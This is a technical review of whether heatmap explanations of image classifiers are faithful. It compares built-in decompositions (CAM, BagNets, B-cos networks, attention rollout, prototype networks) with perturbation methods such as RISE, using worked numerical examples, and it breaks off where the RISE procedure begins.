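# Faithfulness of Built-in and Perturbation-Based Explanations for Image Classifiers

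## What does it mean for an explanation of an image classifier to be faithful?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "wolf" or "husky". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical settings (weights) from labelled examples. Developers don't specify what the network should look for, so they may not know what in a picture it relies on, even when it is accurate. Researchers have devised many methods for finding out. The most common output is a heatmap, which scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the classifier's output. Engineers use heatmaps to check that a factory's defect detector responds to defects, and medical researchers do the same for tumour classifiers.

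A heatmap serves that purpose only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier uses. Some methods build the map from quantities inside the network. Others don't look inside the network, but repeatedly hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. It is hard to settle which approach gives the more faithful map, partly because "what the classifier uses" has more than one meaning.

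### What a classifier computes

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per category, called a class score or logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it, for logits $o_1, o_2, \dots$, as

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(o_i)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for wolf, husky and fox into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the order of the logits but discards their overall level, so logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities. Explaining a logit is therefore a different task from explaining a probability. If hiding a patch of the image lowers all three logits by the same amount, the wolf logit drops but the wolf probability does not change.

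Most image classifiers use one of two designs for the layers before the logits. The first, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern appears at each place. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps, so their cells respond to larger and more complicated patterns on a coarser grid. Many such networks then average each of the last feature maps into a single number and compute the logits as weighted sums of these averages. Before the averaging, a cell at the top left of a feature map corresponds roughly to the top left of the picture. The last feature maps are therefore an attractive place to look for an explanation, although there are hundreds of them and none is specific to one class.

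Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the main alternative, the vision transformer, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A 64×64 image with patches four pixels wide gives 256 vectors. The network adds information about each patch's position and one extra learned vector, the class token (CLS), which does not represent any part of the image. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, and the weights form an attention matrix. After the last layer, the classifier computes its logits from the class token alone. Unlike a convolutional network, which has the importance of neighbouring pixels built into every layer, a vision transformer must learn most spatial relations from data.

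This difference affects how people train the two designs. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the target data. Pretraining means training first on a large general dataset, such as the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained network on the target task, usually with a new last layer. Probing freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small classifier, the probe, on the network's features. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet without strong regularization fell a few percentage points short of comparable convolutional networks, but matched or beat them after pretraining on 14 to 300 million images. The gap can be severe on small datasets. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a small vision transformer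 from scratch to separate good from defective products. It reached a balanced accuracy of 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

### The wolf and the snow

For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then fitted a simple linear classifier, or probe, to features from an early layer of Google's pretrained Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

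An explanation of an image classifier is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. This standard definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, is about text models, but the definitions also apply to image classifiers. If a classifier labels a husky a wolf because of the snow around it, a heatmap that marks the snow is faithful. A heatmap that traces the animal is much more plausible, but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination the worst case, for instance when such an explanation is shown to a judge who is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

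Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number of students who mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. The experiment also measures whether explanations are useful, which is separate from whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

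They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The snow classifier is a partial exception, since its makers planted the flaw and so already knew about it. But even there, a heatmap that highlights the snow shows only where the classifier is responding, and the viewer has to infer whether it is responding to snow or just to light pixels low in the frame.

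The same objection applies to the common practice of scoring a heatmap by its overlap with a human-drawn outline of the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier partly relies on the road, scoring against a box drawn around the car penalises a heatmap that correctly highlights the road.

Recent medical work shows that overlap and faithfulness can be only loosely connected. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They then trained a second version with an extra objective that rewarded heatmaps for shifting with the image when it was cropped or flipped. The hottest pixel lay inside the tumour in 27% of images for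 the first version and 36% for the second. On three tests that alter the image and measure how the output changes, the second version did better on one, worse on another and tied on the third. The two differences were smaller than the spread between the study's five data splits, so the safest reading is that faithfulness did not measurably change.

For pituitary tumours, both versions were more than 94% accurate, although the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. Overlap with the tumour cannot show whether the heatmaps were poor or whether they correctly showed that the classifier relied on something else. The second explanation is plausible because earlier research had shown that information outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset.

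### Behaviour and mechanism

Faithfulness, as distinct from plausibility, can still mean two things. Behavioural faithfulness is agreement between a heatmap and how the output changes when someone changes the image. For example, if the heatmap for a "wolf" prediction highlights the snow, covering the snow should lower the wolf probability. Mechanistic faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the computation inside the network. Most researchers who measure the faithfulness of heatmaps mean the behavioural kind. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) want an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Jia and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean whether removing or inserting the top-ranked pixels changes the predicted class's probability under one stated way of altering pixels.

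An explanation can match a classifier's outputs without matching how the classifier computes them. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of sorting algorithms, which put a list into the same order by quite different steps. The paper demonstrates the problem with a transcoder, a small network trained to imitate a layer of a larger network in a more readable form. The original layer computed absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature dedicated to that point, a memorised answer that the original layer did not contain.

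Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. Sorting algorithms cast doubt on the assumption, because two of them can produce the same output through different steps. The problem also arises in practice with image classifiers. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) constructed two probes with identical predictions and very different heatmaps. At least one of those heatmaps is misleading if a faithful explanation must reflect the model's behaviour, but both could be right if it must reflect the model's internal mechanism, because the weights differ.

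A heatmap is also limited because it gives each region one number, which can describe a classifier only roughly when the effect of one region depends on another. Suppose the wolf score is the larger of two numbers, the amount of snow on the left and the amount on the right, and a photograph has plenty of snow, equally split between the two sides. Hiding either side leaves the score unchanged, but hiding both brings it to zero. If each side's importance is the drop caused by hiding it, both sides get zero, although together they account for the whole score. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) acknowledge in *FunnyBirds* that tests that delete one part of an object at a time have the same limit, because they assume a simplified model that handles each part separately, and the real network may not work that way.

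Any explanation simple enough to read loses some faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues observed in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the complete description of the model, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject the yes-or-no question of whether a method is faithful, and ask how faithful it is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs.

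### Explanations from inside and from outside

A perturbation-based explanation is a heatmap made by repeatedly altering parts of the image and recording the classifier's output. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers the image with random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the classifier outputs for the masked image. It needs no access to the model's weights, gradients or feature maps, so the same procedure works on any architecture.

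A built-in explanation comes directly from quantities that the network computes while it classifies. BagNets, for example, apply a linear classifier to features from each small patch of the image, so the patch scores are already part of the classification. When the regional scores add up to the class score, the explanation is an exact decomposition of that score.

For most networks, practitioners use whichever explanation method is customary for the architecture, and that method may not be built in. Jia and colleagues compared four architectures. They used Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's feature maps by the gradient of the class score, for two convolutional networks and for Swin, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid of features and has no class token. For the fourth, a vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices across layers. They call rollout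 a "native readout" and Grad-CAM a "post-hoc proxy".

The distinction is reasonable, but it is one of degree. A network does not need gradients to classify an image; Grad-CAM computes them afterwards. Rollout starts from matrices that the network computes, but averages and multiplies them in ways the network never does, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. For Grad-CAM, this difference from the network's own computation can matter. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that the maps of a related method, HiResCAM, reflect the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, Grad-CAM suggests that a network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the picture contributed. Jacovi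 and Goldberg advise treating any label such as "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test, and "native" deserves the same caution.

### What each kind can promise

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, split faithfulness into two conditions, which makes it easier to say where each family of explanations can fail. The first is agreement, which requires the scores to predict the effect of intervening on the model to within a stated tolerance. If the scores imply a change of $\hat{\Delta}$ in a logit and the observed change is $\Delta$, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}|$ must not exceed that tolerance. The second is validity, which requires the intervention to be of a kind included in the model's training. The team works at Guide Labs, which trains language models on partly masked text to satisfy the second condition, so the definition suits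 its own approach. Few ordinary image classifiers would meet the definition, but it is still useful because it distinguishes two problems that the word "faithful" covers.

By this standard, the weak point of perturbation methods is validity. A photograph covered in grey or black blotches may look unlike anything in the training data, and the drop in probability may then be due as much to the blotches as to the loss of the snow. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem in their synthetic bird images by including birds with missing parts in the training set, but someone given a finished classifier can rarely do this. A perturbation method does record how the output actually changed for the masks it tried. However, two classifiers that respond identically to every masked image receive the same heatmap, even if they compute those responses differently.

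Agreement is the weak point of methods that read the inside. For gradients the reason is simple: a gradient measures the effect of a vanishingly small change, whereas the user usually wants to know what would happen without the snow. Exact decompositions avoid that approximation and can still fail to predict the effect of an edit. Write the class score of image $x$ as a sum of regional scores, $S(x) = \sum_j r_j(x)$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the snow covered. The score then falls by

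$$S(x) - S(x') = \sum_j \left[ r_j(x) - r_j(x') \right]$$

Covering the snow lowers the total by the snow's own score if the covered region contributes nothing and every other region's score stays the same. Either condition can fail, because every patch's vector in a vision transformer depends on all the others, and each cell of the last feature map in a deep convolutional network depends on a large part of the image. Suppose the snow scores 3 and the animal 1, for a total of 4. With the snow covered, the network may score the animal at 2.5 and the covered area at 0, so the total falls by 1.5 rather than 3. The heatmap exactly described the calculation for the original photograph but poorly predicted the effect of covering the snow.

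## What do built-in explanations read from the network, and how exact are they?

A heatmap's values can add up exactly to a class score only if the network's calculation of that score can be written as a sum over image locations. The last step of some convolutional networks has this form, and researchers have designed other networks in which the whole calculation does. Ordinary vision transformers lack it, and their usual heatmap, attention rollout, is a much rougher reconstruction.

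### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, turned the averaging and weighted sum at the end of many convolutional networks into an explanation, class activation mapping (CAM). Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in the grid, $w^c_k$ the weight that links feature map $k$ to class $c$, and $b^c$ a constant known as the bias. The logit is then

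$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result, so the weights can move inside the average:

$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. The logit is the mean of the map's cells plus the bias, which is not part of any cell. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

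Suppose a tiny network has no bias and two 2×2 feature maps, one that responds to fur and one to snow. The weights for "wolf" are 1 for fur and 1.5 for snow, and the weights for "husky" are 2 and −0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snow feature map | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CAM for "wolf" | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
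| CAM for "husky" | 8 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Snow supplies 3 of the 4 points in the wolf logit and counts against "husky". The wolf and husky maps use the same features with different weights. On a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues' map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while their map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

CAM needs a network that ends with averaging and one linear layer. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of several older networks to fit this design, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. They also removed some late convolutional layers to get a finer grid, for instance 14×14 cells instead of 7×7 in GoogLeNet.

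The decomposition is exact for logits but not for probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the maps but not the softmax output, and Gairola and colleagues used this to build their two probes with identical predictions.

### Where Grad-CAM is exact

Grad-CAM does without the special ending. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map, averages those gradients into one weight per map, and adds up the weighted maps:

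$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right)$$

In a network with CAM's ending, raising one cell of map $k$ by a small amount raises the map's average by $1/Z$ of that amount and changes the logit by $w^c_k/Z$ of it. The logit's gradient is therefore $w^c_k/Z$ at every cell, and so is the average gradient over the map. Grad-CAM at the last layer of such a network is the class activation map divided by $Z$, after ReLU replaces the negative values with zero.

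Rescaling the map for display removes the constant but not the effect of the ReLU. In the example above, the ReLU removes the evidence against "husky" and leaves a map of 8, 0, 0, 0, whose mean is 2 although the husky logit is 1. *Grad-CAM* gives two reasons for using the ReLU: users want to see the features that support a class, and the maps locate objects better. Without the ReLU, the error rate for locating the main object in ImageNet photographs rose from 60% to 75%. The second reason concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness.

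In networks with several layers between the feature maps and the logits, Grad-CAM is an approximation for two reasons. First, the gradient describes only a very small change, so the weights are what *Grad-CAM* calls a "partial linearization" of the later layers. Second, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map. Suppose a feature map has the value 5 in two cells, and the gradient is +2 in one and −2 in the other. Multiplying cell by cell gives contributions of +10 and −10, but the average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM drops the feature. HiResCAM avoids this second error by multiplying before it adds. Grad-CAM's maps also look steadily worse at earlier layers.

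### BagNets

Each cell of a class activation map may depend on a large part of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, designed BagNets to avoid this. A BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, that replaces many of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position, so each cell of the last layer depends only on a patch of the image 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

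The network computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier converts them into one score per class. The logit is the average of these scores over the $N$ patches:

$$y^c(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} s^c(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ contains only the pixels of patch $p$. The formula has the same form as CAM's, but each term refers to one small part of the image. It also implies that the arrangement of the patches does not affect the output. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would produce more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

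With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet ranked the correct category among its top five of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, an earlier network. BagNets are slower than ResNet-50, processing 155 images per second compared with 570.

The patch scores showed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The networks also labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces resembled apples. Heatmaps that highlight the fingers or the cucumber are faithful, even though they look implausible.

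A BagNet's heatmap shows exactly how much each patch adds to the score, but it doesn't show how the deep network computes that amount from the pixels in the patch. Brendel and Bethge therefore use "interpretability" only for how the model combines evidence from patches.

### B-cos networks

BagNets get an exact sum by preventing distant parts of the image from interacting. B-cos networks allow such interactions and still divide the logit among individual pixels. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, started from the basic operation of a neural network, in which a unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds up the products. The result equals the length of $w$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length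 1, written $\hat{w}$, and multiplies the ordinary result by a power of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^{\top} x \cdot \left| \cos(x, \hat{w}) \right|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 1$ the extra factor disappears. With a larger $B$ the unit responds weakly unless its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For example, with $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $B = 2$, the input $(6, 8)$ points in the same direction as $\hat{w}$, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 10. The input $(10, 0)$ has the same length but a cosine of 0.6, so an ordinary unit would output 6 and the B-cos unit outputs 3.6.

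The extra factor depends on the input, but for any given image it is just a number. A unit that multiplies its output by 0.6 gives the same result as a unit whose weights are all 0.6 times as large. Each layer therefore multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $\tilde{W}(a)$, whose entries are fixed once the image is fixed. A sequence of matrix multiplications is equivalent to multiplication by one matrix, so the whole network reduces to

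$$y(x) = \tilde{W}_L(a_L) \cdots \tilde{W}_2(a_2)\, \tilde{W}_1(x)\, x = W(x)\,x$$

The logit for class $c$ is the sum over all input values $i$ of $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$, and each term is the contribution of one input value. For the unit above with the input $(6, 8)$, the contributions are 3.6 and 6.4, which add up to the output of 10.

This sum is complete only because the network has no biases. An ordinary network with ReLU units also reduces to a matrix for each image, as Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, explain, but with a remainder:

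$$y(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x)$$

A unit that computes $\max(0,\, 2x + 3)$ outputs 5 when $x$ is 1. The input contributes 2 and the bias contributes 3. In a deep network, these bias contributions pass through all the later layers, and their total, $b(x)$, varies from image to image but can't be attributed to any pixel. A heatmap made from $W(x)$, which is the gradient in these networks, leaves out $b(x)$.

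*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to normalisation layers, which rescale a network's intermediate values to keep training stable. These layers usually add a learned constant, and batch normalisation layers also subtract a stored average when the trained network is in use. Both act as biases, so the B-cos versions of these layers omit them.

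The map leaves out two constants. The first is a fixed number added to every logit after the network's own calculation, which gives each class a low default probability. It is the same for every image and does not affect the map. The second is the contribution of the position information that B-cos vision transformers add to each patch. Part of the logit comes from this information, so the decomposition over patches is not quite exact for transformers. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that a map over the patches alone is incomplete, although this did not make the maps worse in their experiments.

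Completeness does not depend on $B$. A bias-free network with $B = 1$ also has an exact sum, but its matrix $W(x)$ is usually hard to interpret. The exponent is meant to make the matrix readable. A B-cos unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when weights and input point in the same direction. Training that rewards a high logit for the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 93.5% with $B = 1$, 93.2% with $B = 2$ and 92.4% with $B = 2.5$. The best B-cos networks exceed 80% on ImageNet, and Arya and colleagues have shown how to convert pretrained networks instead of training new ones.

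Contributions computed as "weight times input" are zero for black pixels, however much the classifier relied on those pixels, because images normally encode black as zero. B-cos networks avoid this by taking both $r$ and $1 - r$ as inputs for each colour value $r$, so that every pixel has some non-zero inputs.

### Attention rollout

A vision transformer with the original design computes its logits from the class token alone, so the simplest heatmap shows the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer. By that layer, however, each patch's vector already contains information from other patches. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the attention back to the original inputs.

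A transformer layer computes several attention matrices in parallel, one for each "attention head". Row $i$ of a matrix lists the weights with which vector $i$ draws on all the vectors, and each row adds up to 1. Rollout first averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$. It then allows for the residual connection, a link that adds each vector's old value to the result of attention. If the old vectors are $V$, this gives $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. Halving the sum makes the rows add up to 1 again:

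$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Finally, rollout multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers, with the last layer on the left:

$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The heatmap is the class token's row of $R$, excluding the class token's own entry. Some descriptions omit the halving, including *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, discussed below, and *GMAR* (2025), which adds gradients to rollout. Omitting it makes every entry $2^L$ times larger but doesn't change the ranking of the patches.

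Consider a transformer with two layers, one head and three vectors: the class token and two patches, a and b. In layer 1, the class token and b attend only to themselves, and a attends only to b. In layer 2, the class token attends only to a, while a and b attend to themselves. With rows and columns in the order class token, a, b, the mixed matrices are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

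The class token's row of the product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ is half of the first row of $A^{(1)}$ plus half of the second:

$$0.5\,(1,\, 0,\, 0) + 0.5\,(0,\, 0.5,\, 0.5) = (0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$$

Attention in the last layer would give weight only to a. Rollout gives a and b 0.25 each, because half of what the class token received from a's position had come from b.

The equal scores depend on the half-and-half mixture, which is assumed by convention, not measured. If the old vector made up a share $r$ of each mixture and attention the remaining $1 - r$, patch a would score $r(1-r)$ and patch b would score $(1-r)^2$. With $r = 0.8$ the scores are 0.16 and 0.04, so a matters four times as much as b, while with $r = 0.2$ they are 0.16 and 0.64, and the ratio is reversed. The true balance depends on the sizes of the vectors, which the attention matrices do not contain.

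Attention weights set the proportions in which a layer mixes value vectors, which are transformed versions of its input vectors. Rollout ignores the value vectors, so if b's were zero, a would receive nothing from b, but rollout would still give b 0.25. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward layers, which transform each vector separately after attention and do a large part of the network's computation. It doesn't use the logits either, so on any image it gives the same heatmap for "wolf" and "husky", and it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

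Abnar and Zuidema called rollout post hoc and warned that it rests on many simplifying assumptions. They tested it on language models, not on images. In a small transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, they replaced each word in turn with a blank and recorded the change in the output. The rank correlation between these changes and the class token's last-layer scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. For a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

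Multiplying attention matrices across many layers can also blur the result. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analysed rollout in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of a matrix. It ranges from 0, when all rows are identical, to 1, when two rows have no overlap. In their trained models it shrank with depth, meaning the rows became more alike. If an image classifier behaved the same way, the class token's heatmap would be almost the same as the map for any patch, so little of it would be specific to the classification. Biccari and colleagues did not test image classifiers. They describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads information and state explicitly that it is not a faithful account of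 the whole model.

These properties complicate Jia and colleagues' contrast between "native" rollout and "post-hoc" Grad-CAM. Their four networks include a ResNet and a DenseNet, which normally end in average pooling and one linear layer. When Grad-CAM is applied to the feature maps that enter the pooling, it matches an exact decomposition except for the missing negative cells. Rollout has no comparable guarantee in any ordinary vision transformer. If rollout scores better than Grad-CAM in a test, the reason is not obviously that it is closer to the network's own computation.

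### Adding the class to attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept rollout's multiplication across layers but changed the matrices. They begin by assigning a relevance of 1 to the class they want to explain. They pass this relevance backwards through every layer, including the feed-forward layers, and divide it at each step among the inputs according to what each contributed. This yields a relevance $R^{(\ell)}$ for every attention weight in layer $\ell$. They multiply it by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

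$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_h \left( \nabla A^{(\ell)} \odot R^{(\ell)} \right)^{+}$$

Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and the plus sign means that negative values are removed. The gradient makes the map specific to a class and gives more weight to heads that affect the score, whereas rollout weights all heads equally.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, later simplified the rule by replacing $R^{(\ell)}$ with the attention weights. In the three-token example, suppose that the gradient for the wolf logit is 2 on the class token's attention to a and −1 on a's attention to b. The rule sets the second product to zero because it is negative, so a scores 2 and b scores 0. If both gradients are 1 for the fox logit, a and b each score 1. Rollout would give a and b 0.25 each for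 both logits.

Unlike rollout, the method Chefer and colleagues published in 2020 produces a map that depends on the class, but it does not decompose the logit exactly. Its scores do not add up to the logit, it discards evidence against a class, and its gradients describe only small changes. Chefer and colleagues did not claim exactness, and their stated goal was to do better on the field's accepted benchmarks. In B-cos transformers, the matrix $W(x)$ covers the attention weights, the value vectors and the feed-forward layers together, so there is no need to reconstruct a map from attention alone.

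### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains a classification by comparison with examples. The best-known, ProtoPNet, learns a set of prototypes for each class, each corresponding to a patch of a training image. The network compares every cell of its last feature maps with each prototype, producing a grid called a similarity map. To score a class, it multiplies the highest value in each map by a weight for that class and adds up the results. The explanation pairs a region of the new image with a prototype, implying that the region looks like, for example, part of a known bird.

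The network compares feature vectors rather than pictures. Brendel and Bethge (2019) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) objected that two images can have similar features without sharing anything a person would recognise. A viewer shown two beaks may assume that the network matched their shape, when it may have matched their colour or something in the background.

The similarity of features determines the class score, so the explanation is faithful to that step however viewers interpret the pictures. But defending the method on this ground alone gives up much of its appeal, which is the claim that people can understand the comparison by looking at it.

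*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) defends ProtoPNet on a different point, the way its matches are displayed. Researchers often draw a box around the most similar region, which can be misleading. In one example, the box covered almost the whole bird and gave its eyes a high importance, whereas the similarity map gave them none. Opłatek and colleagues recommend multiplying each similarity map by its class weight and adding up the maps, which improved the agreement with the effects of removing parts of the bird. The summed map shows more accurately where the network found a match, but not what the matching regions have in common. It is also not an exact decomposition of the class score, because ProtoPNet computes that score from only the highest value of each similarity map, while the sum includes all the values.

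### From cells to pixels

CAM divides the logit exactly among the cells of the last feature maps, but users want to know about regions of the image. The usual practice is to enlarge the map to the size of the image and overlay it. With a 14×14 grid and an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, but the cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can influence it, is usually far larger.

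A layer with 3×3 filters lets each cell draw on its immediate neighbours in the layer below. Four such layers in a row give a receptive field 9 pixels wide. If each layer also halves the resolution, a step to a neighbouring cell covers twice as many pixels as in the layer before, and the width is

$$1 + 2\,(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31$$

After seven layers of this kind, each cell can draw on a region 255 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image. A high score in a cell over the wolf's head may therefore depend partly on snow at the bottom of the picture. For this reason, Brendel and Bethge find it unclear how CAM's heatmaps relate to the pixels. The receptive field is only the largest area that can affect a cell's score, and pixels near its centre often have more influence than those near its edge. CAM does not show how much of a cell's score comes from the part of the image beneath it.

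Vision transformers have the same problem from the first layer, because attention can connect any two patches. In the three-token example, the vector at a's position already contained information from b when the class token attended to it. A coarse grid adds to the uncertainty. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with 64×64 images, the last feature maps of the Swin transformer had 2×2 cells, so its Grad-CAM heatmap was only four numbers stretched over the image.

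BagNets avoid the problem by keeping the receptive field small, and B-cos networks avoid it by carrying the decomposition back to the pixels. But a B-cos map depends on which quantities are counted as weights. In a B-cos transformer, the attention matrix is part of $W(x)$, even though the patches determine it. If patch b causes the class token to attend more strongly to patch a, the map attributes the resulting increase to a. The total is still exact, but b gets no score for its part in that increase.

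### Contributions and removals

A region's score can differ from the effect of removing the region, as in the earlier example of the covered snow. This can happen even when the map refers to exact pixels. For the input $(6, 8)$, the B-cos unit with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ had an output of 10, of which the second value contributed 6.4. Setting that value to zero leaves $(6, 0)$, whose cosine with the weights is 0.6, and the output falls by 7.84 to 2.16. The drop is larger than 6.4 because the second value also improved the match between the input and the weights, which increased the first value's contribution.

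BagNets rule out this kind of interaction between distant patches. Covering one patch cannot change the score of another that does not overlap it. Brendel and Bethge express this as an equation for a set of separate changes $\delta_i$ to the image:

$$y(x) - y\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[\, y(x) - y(x + \delta_i) \,\big]$$

If changes to an image are further apart than the width of a patch, their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. The effect of a single change may still differ from the score in the heatmap, because the network also gives a score to a patch covered in grey. If a patch of snow adds 3 points to the wolf logit and a grey patch in its place adds 1, covering the snow lowers the logit by 2. Patches also overlap, so covering a small area changes the scores of all the patches that include any part of it.

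Brendel and Bethge also used the equation to test ordinary networks. They divided images into squares and replaced about a quarter of the squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the sum of the separate effects closely tracked the joint effect once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide. The agreement was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks, where the effect of hiding two regions together can differ considerably from the sum of the effects of hiding each one.

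## What does RISE estimate, and how does it differ from other perturbation methods?

The effect of hiding one region can depend on which others are visible, so a perturbation method needs a rule for which combinations of regions to hide and how to turn the results into one score per region. RISE hides random combinations and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the masked images in which that pixel is visible. Other methods use different rules and can produce very different heatmaps for the same classifier and image.

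### How RISE makes a heatmap

Petsiuk and colleagues describe a short procedure. The numbers below are their settings for photographs 224 pixels wide.

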